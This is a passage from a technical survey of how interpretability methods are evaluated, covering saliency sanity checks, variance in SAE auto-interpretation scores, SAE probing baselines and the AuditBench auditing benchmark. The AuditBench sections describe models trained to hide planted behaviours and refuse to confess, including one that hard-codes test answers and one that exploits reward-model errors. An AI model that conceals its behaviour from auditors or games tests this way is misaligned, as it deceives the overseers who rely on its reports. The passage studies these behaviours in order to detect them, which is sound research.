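where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps in a small region, σ_AB is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the whole factor is close to zero. The test then reports that the map changed completely, which counts as the best result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so part of their success may come from noise.

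The other objection is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whether or not they are random. A faithful map should leave the grass blank in both cases. Strong activations in the early layers also tend to remain influential. For a single unit with random weights, Binder and colleagues prove that a group of inputs has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more than a group of the same size that is at least five times as strong.

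Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have connections that skip over layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed little, so a good explanation should have changed little too. The same problem affects any control that randomises one component when the rest of the system can still produce similar output.

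Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a map at all, but that researchers should not rank the methods that pass by the size of the change.

### Repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once, so layer order no longer matters. It also replaces similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after randomisation. Maps that are noisy from the start would have less room to become more complex, so noise should no longer give a method an advantage.

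In a 2023 workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues reported that both changes made the metric more reliable. The changes address the objections about noise, similarity and layer order, but they do not alter the task, so a researcher still has to choose images for which the explanations of a trained and a random network should differ.

Researchers also kept using the original tests as a minimum requirement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in images. Using the tests this way is consistent with Binder and colleagues' advice, as long as nobody treats a larger change as a better explanation. Ranking the methods that pass requires another measure. Occlusion is one option, but a classifier may fail on a blurred image because the image is unusual, as with the blanked pixels in ROAR, and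 different ways of hiding a region give different results.

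## The steps between a tool's output and its score

The steps after a method produces its output can also make its score misleading. In automated interpretation, for example, one language model (the explainer) describes each latent and another (the scorer) tests the description. A low score can come from the latent, the description, the scorer, or the passages sampled.

### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

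Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices matter. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed to score about 250 latents per experiment on four metrics:

- simulation, the correlation between the activations that the scorer predicts and the real ones;
- detection, which tests whether the scorer can pick out the passages that activate the latent;
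- fuzzing, which tests whether it can tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones;
- purity, which tests whether the passages that activate the latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

They then varied four parts of the pipeline separately. They used four collections of text, from general web pages to computer code. For each latent, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated it most, and did this five times. They compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and reworded each description three times. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. For comparison, they scored three SAE designs with everything else fixed.

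The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent, for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Metric | Text collection | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

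The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 59% instead of 50% for the share of variance in simulation scores on Pythia that comes from the draw. On either set of figures, the pipeline accounts for far more variance than the SAE design.

This comparison needs some care because it adds up four sources on one side and has only one on the other. As with the similar SAEs in Chanin's audit, the designs may also be about equally good. Some variation between text collections is also legitimate, because a latent may respond to a pattern that is common in code and rare on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but they found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text, where specialised latents are a less likely explanation.

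### A shift shared by every latent

In van der Ben and colleagues' table, the average simulation scores on Pythia for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. This is a large exception to their conclusion that average scores stay stable while the scores of individual latents change. If each latent's passages had varied independently, the standard error of an average over 239 latents would have been only about 0.02, so something that all the latents shared must have changed between draws. For instance, each draw may have taken passages at the same ranks and in the same order for every latent, although the paper does not examine this.

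A shared shift does little harm when a researcher scores two SAEs on the same draw, because both scores move together, but it is a serious problem when the scores come from different papers. Chanin's audit kept one pipeline throughout and averaged over many latents, which may explain why automated interpretation was so repeatable there.

Scores for individual latents are less reliable, even within one pipeline. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that the descriptions agree would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

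Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation on several draws and calculate two quantities. One is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = *σ*²_between / (*σ*²_between + *σ*²_within)

They consider an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.5 unreliable. The ICC across draws was at most 0.35 for every metric on both models. Rewording the descriptions gave an ICC of at least 0.65 for every metric except fuzzing, which stayed below 0.3.

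The other quantity is the overlap between the highest-scoring latents in different draws, which should be at least twice what chance would produce. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average, so an average overlap of about 0.8 would pass. This standard is lenient, and a researcher choosing latents for steering would need much better agreement.

### Scoring latents without a description

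Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explainer in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell which passages activate it, even if no one can describe the pattern.

In Paulo and Belrose's main test, the evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They took the test themselves on 105 latents and averaged 64% overall and 78% on the passages with the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its per-latent scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

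A version that needs less compute uses a small embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, then checks whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. Standard embedding models did poorly at this, so Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned one.

Both tests remove the influence of the explainer and the wording, but someone still has to choose the text and draw the passages. Those two choices accounted for most of the variance in simulation, detection and purity scores. The tests also can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned. For example, the latent for "papers" in Heap and colleagues' random network would probably do very well on the intruder test.

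Running an intruder test alongside the usual scoring can still help explain a low score. If a latent does well on the intruder test but its description scores badly, the explainer or the scorer is more likely to be the cause. If both results are poor, the latent itself may have no clear pattern.

### Tracing a low score to its source

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for making this diagnosis across a whole SAE and applies it to 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B. Three explainers each described every latent, and three metrics scored each description, giving nine scores per latent.

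The researcher first looks at pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and decides whether they split one concept arbitrarily. For each remaining latent, they read the activating passages, then the descriptions, and judge whether the two match. If they don't, the researcher decides why. The latent may respond to unrelated passages, which is a fault of the SAE, or the explainers may have missed a pattern in the spelling or the context. A classifier trained on these decisions labels the latents nobody has inspected.

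Comparing metrics can help with the diagnosis. For example, if the detection score is high and the fuzzing score is low, the explainer probably identified the topic but missed which words matter.

DECODE treats agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers may share a bias. One explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is also the scorer. Fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable, supplies a third of the scores. The human reading of the passages is the most important part of the procedure because it is the only check that does not depend on another language model's description or score.

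### How AuditBench tests tools

AuditBench's investigator agent conducts a whole investigation, so a useful signal can disappear at many more points. The test models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each hidden behaviour in two ways:

- Conversation training used 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour.
- Document training used 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way.

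Each model was also trained not to confess, in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model evasive answers to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also gives it confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession gives 56 models.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' first set of results, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the second stage, KTO, and about 2% after it. Conversation-trained models confessed on about 9% before and about 1% after.

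The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, always has ordinary chat. Twelve of the 13 configurations add a tool:

- Three black-box tools change how the agent samples from the model. Text completion continues raw text without chat formatting, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply.
- Scaffolded versions of these three use another model to write up to 100 varied prompts, and return all the results at once.
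- Petri, an automated auditing program, supplies summaries of 50 conversations it has already held with the model.
- The five white-box tools are an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering: honesty steering and a version based on prefilled confessions.

Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

| Configuration | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
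| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Plain and scaffolded text completion give the same access to the model, yet their success rates differ by about 23 percentage points. How a tool presents its access can therefore matter more than the access itself. This affects the comparison with white-box tools, because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle always returned results for the same 50 prompts. The agent could not use them on a conversation it found suspicious, whereas the scaffolded tools accepted a hint about what to look for. AuditBench compares complete tools, so a low score for one is only weak evidence about the underlying method.

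### Results by type of training

The average for the white-box tools hides large differences between groups of models.

| Target models | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for the default | 86.6% |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points below the default | 82.6% |
| Conversations, SFT | About level with the default, near 34% | About 31% for both conversation groups together |
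| Conversations, KTO | 3.8 points below the default | See above |

Averaged across all 56 models, the white-box tools score within half a point of the default. That average alone would look like a tie, although the tools helped on one group of models and did harm on two others.

The overall figure for scaffolded text completion is just as misleading, because nearly all its advantage comes from document-trained models, which learned their behaviour from raw text and tend to reproduce it when asked to continue raw text. The 31% in the table is calculated from the tool's overall rate and its two results on those models. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the default and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

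These are corrected results. While checking 11,060 transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some KTO models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had trained them to do this. The team fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

The behaviour also has to be present for a tool to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. Every tool may fail on a model because it rarely shows its behaviour.

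### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested on their own but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

The simplest problem is that the agent hardly uses the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but an agent with the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could prefill the model's response often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

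A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a better strategy. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as default agents. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that default agents almost never raised. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents then investigated the false confessions. On document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

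Petri helped with some behaviours but not others. Agents with Petri found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default, but they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Neither of these larger differences is visible in the overall difference of 4.6 points between Petri and the default.

The third cause is that the agent sees the evidence but does not reach the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE returned a latent described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for hard-coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents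 mistook it for flattery.

The gap does not appear in every case. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the default agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, the agent discovered it in 8 of 16, after latents about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With the activation oracle, it discovered it in 14 of 16. The SAE result would be weak evidence by itself, because two equally good configurations would differ this much about 1.5% of the time, and AuditBench has 672 combinations of tool and model from which to pick an example. The transcripts make the result more convincing because they show how the latents changed the investigation.

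### Testing a tool's output without the agent

To find where the signal disappears, Sheshadri and colleagues ran two tests that leave out the investigation.

In the single-turn test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigator agent is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference between their results can't be due to one using a more capable model.

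In the strong-evidence test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the true behaviour and judges whether each piece of output reveals it or would lead an auditor towards it. A tool passes on a model if at least 10% of its outputs qualify. This test is easier because the judge only has to recognise the evidence, not come up with the hypothesis.

The two tests help to explain why an agent did no better with a tool than without it.

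| Strong evidence in the output? | Correct guess from the output alone? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The tool, which may reveal little |
| Yes | No | The step from evidence to hypothesis |
| Yes | Yes | How the agent uses the tool |

These tests did not always use the output that the agent saw. The SAE test, for example, used one prompt ("What is your goal?"), while the agent's tool used 50. A judge that knows the answer may also find hints that no investigator would notice, even though its instructions exclude very subtle ones. As a negative control, the judge could assess the same output against a behaviour the model does not have. The rate of "strong evidence" ratings would then show how often it sees a connection that isn't there.

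Another approach keeps the investigator fixed and strengthens the signal. *Distill to Detect* (2026) amplifies a hidden preference in the model under investigation and applies AuditBench's investigator before and after, with the same prompts and scoring rule. If the investigator succeeds only afterwards, the original signal was too weak for it. If it still fails, the investigator or the scoring is a more likely cause.

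### 896 runs or 56 models

How much these success rates can support depends on what counts as one observation. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent observations, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

But the 16 runs on one model are not independent. Some behaviours are easy to find and others nearly impossible, so runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all 16 would have the same result and each model would count as one test. The standard error would then be √(0.355 × 0.645 / 56) ≈ 0.064, four times as large.

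The true standard error lies between these two values. It equals the smaller one multiplied by √(1 + 15*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same model. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 0.047. The correlation seems substantial, since in the published counts the default agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17.

The choice greatly affects comparisons between tools. The table shows each tool's difference from the default divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be noise.

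| Tool | Difference from default | If all 896 runs count | If each model counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | +22.5 points | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Honesty steering | −13.2 points | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Petri | −4.6 points | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The last column is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if the two success rates came from different models. Every configuration ran on the same 56 models, so a better analysis would calculate the difference for each model and then the standard error of the mean difference. If the differences had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the standard error would be 30 / √56 ≈ 4 points.

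The right unit also depends on the claim. More runs give a more precise answer about these 56 models. For a claim about other models trained in the same way, the unit has to be the model. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the unit is the behaviour, and there are only 14 because four models share each one. Running the agent 100 times per model would not add any behaviours to the sample.

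### Rebuilt and newer tools

Later work shows that the result for honesty steering depended on the particular tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the tool with new pairs of contrasting examples and a different way of applying the vector. On AuditBench's document-trained models, agents found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with the new tool, compared with about 35% to 39% with the original tool and about 42% to 44% without steering.

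The same general method therefore went from performing worse than ordinary chat to performing roughly as well as scaffolded text completion. The paper attributes the improvement to both changes but does not separate their effects in this comparison. It also reports no results for the conversation-trained models, on which most tools had failed.

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) added nothing in CHIVE but did well on a similar task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave them to an agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such errors. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data, while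 SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found.

The choice of layer was one of two choices in the pipeline that could have hidden this success. The useful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. Another NLA, which read a layer two thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits but not the reward model, so testing only that layer might have produced a negative result.

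The other choice was the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with one from an earlier study and found that it gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals instead of its training data. They added a rule to correct this, adjusted the grader until it matched their own judgements on 22 reports, and then kept it fixed for every run. The change was reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence their tool produces. Grading the same reports with both versions would show how much of the NLA's advantage depends on the change.

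## Whether the task leaves anything for the methods to add

A method can tie with a baseline even when the metric is reliable and the pipeline loses no evidence. If a reader can solve the task from the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, a method that reads the internals correctly cannot improve the result. Researchers can also mistakenly credit a method with a gain that a better baseline would have matched.

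### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE and discovers that a model has a hidden bias towards one brand of car. The model's answers might have revealed the bias to anyone who asked about cars. In that case, the benchmark measures how well the auditor questioned the model, and information from the model's internals may have contributed nothing.

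Zhong and colleagues trained some of Pando's models to explain their hidden rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule. When the explanations were truthful, a reader who saw them was at least as accurate (81.8%) as a reader with the best interpretability method (79.4%).

They also prove a limit on how much any method can add. The proof uses these quantities:

- *D* is the black-box transcript, such as ten inputs and the model's decisions on them.
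- *V* is the explanation the model gives when asked.
- *W* is the interpretability method's output.
- *X* is a new input, and *Y* is the model's decision on it, either 0 or 1.
- *A*(*D*, *V*) is the highest accuracy that any possible predictor could achieve at guessing *Y* from *D*, *V* and *X*.
- *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) is the highest possible accuracy when the predictor also has *W*.

The limit is

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

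The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. It is in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Learning the result of a fair coin flip provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the most any method can provide about a single yes-or-no decision.

If a method's output provides 0.02 nats of information, the limit is √(½ × 0.02) = 0.10, so the best possible accuracy rises by at most 10 percentage points. With 0.005 nats, the limit is 5 points. If the transcript and the explanation already determine the decision, the output adds no information and can't raise the best possible accuracy, however accurate the method is.

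The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more probable answer. Knowing *W* can improve accuracy only by changing the probability of each answer, so the gain cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality bounds this change in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The average of this divergence is the conditional mutual information.

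### How close the limit comes to the real gain

If the two answers are equally likely without *W*, and *W* always makes one of them 60% likely, then *W* raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. The information is 0.0201 nats, which gives a limit of 10.03 points, just above the actual gain of 10.

Now suppose the predictor is already 90% sure of the answer, and *W* changes this to 80% or 100% equally often. *W* provides about 0.075 nats, which limits the accuracy gain to 19 points. But the actual gain is zero, because the predictor's best guess never changes. A tie on accuracy can therefore hide a useful signal when the baseline is already confident. Scoring the predicted probabilities would reveal the signal, since an ideal predictor's average logarithmic score improves by exactly the mutual information.

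The limit applies to ideal predictors, and a language model reading a transcript is not one. A tool that only highlighted the important parts of *D* would provide no new information about *Y*, but it might still help a reader who had overlooked them. That gain, though useful in practice, is not evidence that the tool revealed anything internal. Researchers also usually can't calculate the information, because they would need the true probabilities. The inequality is therefore more useful for designing a task than for analysing its results.

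A benchmark task has to limit black-box access, because a reader who could run the model on *X* would observe *Y*, and no method could add anything. Pando allows ten queries. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting the number of queries, which can let an investigator get the hidden information directly from the model. The criticism is fair in principle, but AuditBench does limit how much its agent can write, and its models were trained not to confess. The default agent failed in almost two thirds of runs, so ordinary chat left room for other methods to improve the results.

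### Probing with and without SAEs

An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents cannot contain any information about an input that the activations lack. An ideal predictor given the activations would gain nothing from the latents. SAEs can therefore improve a probe only by making a concept easier to learn from limited or flawed data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the main ones also used Llama-3.1-8B.

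Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes work like sparse probing in SAEBench, fitting a logistic regression to 16 or 128 selected latents. The five baselines, which all used the raw activations, were ordinary logistic regression, regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers then asked how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they chose the baseline method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. They call the procedure a "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. Choosing the method on validation data prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

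With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because a probe may do well on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit under these easy conditions, so they created four harder ones.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
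|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Best method with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test examples altered, for instance by translation (8 datasets) | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

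The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not reliably identify the best method.

Making a task harder does not necessarily give a method more room to help. With half the labels flipped, the training data contains no information about the right answer, so any method that relies on it will do no better than chance. With 1,024 clean examples, a simple probe may already do as well as possible. An advantage for SAEs could appear only between these extremes, so testing many settings was sensible.

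The covariate-shift results also show a weakness in the SAEs themselves. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

### Early gains that disappeared

Several of Kantamneni and Engels's early results favoured SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they write that they wanted SAEs to win but that the improvements kept disappearing when they tried stronger baselines.

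The first apparent gain came from datasets with very noisy labels. SAE probes won on some of these datasets when the researchers compared each method's best test score. But when they had to choose a method from validation data, as a practitioner would, they could not reliably tell which one would win.

SAE probes also gained from combining information across a whole prompt. The standard probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only one token. The share fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and let both sides use either one token or the whole prompt.

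These percentages probably represent wins on very few datasets. The paper reports using 60 datasets for this comparison, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If that is the right total, the stronger baseline changed the result on a net five datasets. An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used a single dataset and a weaker whole-prompt baseline. Either of these differences could explain why the two studies disagree.

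SAEs also seemed unusually good at exposing faults in datasets. In a collection of human and AI writing, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. At co-author Neel Nanda's suggestion, the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

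The SAE did keep some advantage in a test on CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier based on one SAE latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

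Kantamneni and Engels still think SAEs are convenient for this kind of work because public tools already provide descriptions of their latents. They also expect their probe-based check to miss a fault that is the second or third strongest pattern in a dataset. AUROC doesn't measure either advantage. That would require a different task, such as finding as many faults as possible in an hour.

### Detecting harmful intent

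Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

The team trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They chose this task because it matters in practice and because they thought SAEs would have an advantage. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to depend only on the important concepts, while a probe on the full activations might also learn accidental patterns in the training data.

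The test measured how well the probes handled unfamiliar prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others only in the final test. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The final test had 3,850 examples, which came from different datasets than the training examples.

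An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the final test. The SAE results were worse:

- The best single latent could not fit even the training data well.
- Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the final test.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.
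- A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but 0.048 on the final test. After the further training, the second loss was 0.039.

The linear probe scored within 0.001 of the maximum, so the task could not have shown that SAEs were better. It could still show that they were worse, and it did. The SAE probes scored far lower than the linear probe, and an easy task cannot explain that gap.

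The data preparation favoured the linear probe. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without that help from the SAE, the linear probe might have learned them too and done worse on new prompts.

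Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of their fundamental research on SAEs. They write that these results alone would not have justified the change. They also considered Kantamneni and colleagues' study, other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the shortage of convincing successes. They suspect the field has put too much effort into SAEs, but still recommend SAEs for debugging and exploring data.

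### What the experiment can show about SAEs

Samuel Marks, who later worked on the CHIVE study, objected to the team's interpretation. In an exchange copied below the post, he argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. They might not, even if an SAE found every concept in the model perfectly. He thought there was little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and that the result was better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs.

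The argument is plausible because "harmful intent" may combine dozens of narrower concepts, such as weapons, deception and the wording of particular jailbreaks. A perfect SAE would represent each one separately, so a probe restricted to 20 latents would have to leave some out. A linear probe on the activations has no such restriction. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and write that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe.

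A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made a related objection. All the post's probes used the same layer, which was the best on average for the baselines. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, using this layer will hurt a sparse probe more than a baseline that can combine many weak clues.

Nanda replied to Marks that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

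The result for reconstructed activations supports Nanda. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a linear probe on its output would lose nothing. The probe on the real SAEs' output lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts because these SAEs discarded information that the task required. Marks's argument about sparse classifiers does not explain this loss. His objection holds for the probes on a few latents, because those probes' poor results could come from the SAEs or from the assumption that a few concepts are enough.

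Marks would accept a different test as fair, one in which a person uses the latents' descriptions to decide which latents a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with a language model making the choice. On three datasets with altered test examples, the language model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers kept only the top-ranked ones. Keeping a single latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. On the third, the paper reports that AUROC "increases" by 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, so AUROC presumably fell. The gains were small compared with the loss caused by altering the examples.

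### A task that word deletion solves

Marks had earlier worked on SHIFT, a method that uses human judgement in this way and first appeared in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Its test task was to tell professors from nurses after training on biographies in which gender always revealed the profession. A researcher inspects the latents that most affect the classifier, switches off those related to gender, and can then train the classifier further. The SCR metric automates SHIFT and uses the same task.

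SHIFT appeared to solve the problem completely, but so did the much simpler method of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reports the effect of these deletions. The table gives accuracy on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

| Classifier | Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
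| Trained on the biased data | 4 | 63% |
| SHIFT, with further training | 4 | 93% |
| Trained on balanced data | 4 | 93% |
| Trained on biased data without gendered words | 4 | 86.5% |
| Trained on biased data without gendered words | 1 | 93.7% |

At the layer SHIFT used, word deletion closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the biased classifier and the one trained on balanced data. Word deletion matched SHIFT only at an earlier layer. The comparison is fair because a practitioner can choose the layer, but it does not show that the two methods work equally well at the same layer.

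SHIFT also seems to have relied largely on individual words. The original experiment switched off 55 latents. Switching off only the ten from the SAE at the model's input, before the model has combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55 (both without further training). Switching off the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst combination of gender and profession was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% for the ten.

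In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks (2025) accepts the criticism and worries that SHIFT may be only "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. Marks recommends comparing a method with the best existing baseline under the same restrictions on data and access, even if the researchers didn't know about it when they designed the task. SHIFT may still have one advantage here, because inspecting latents could reveal that gender is the problem, while word deletion works only if the researcher already knows this.

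### Tasks that leave more room

In all these examples, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or remove and could describe it with labelled examples or a list of words. Ordinary machine learning is very good at such tasks. Marks (2025), in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, therefore suggests that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best standard methods whenever a behaviour is easy to produce and recognise.

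Interpretability has a better chance of adding something when researchers can't collect the right data or judge the model's output. Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on positive X-rays that all come from one hospital and negative ones that all come from another. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data could require moving sick patients. Another example is a model that cheats on a programming task too subtly for reviewers to notice, but internally represents that it is cheating.

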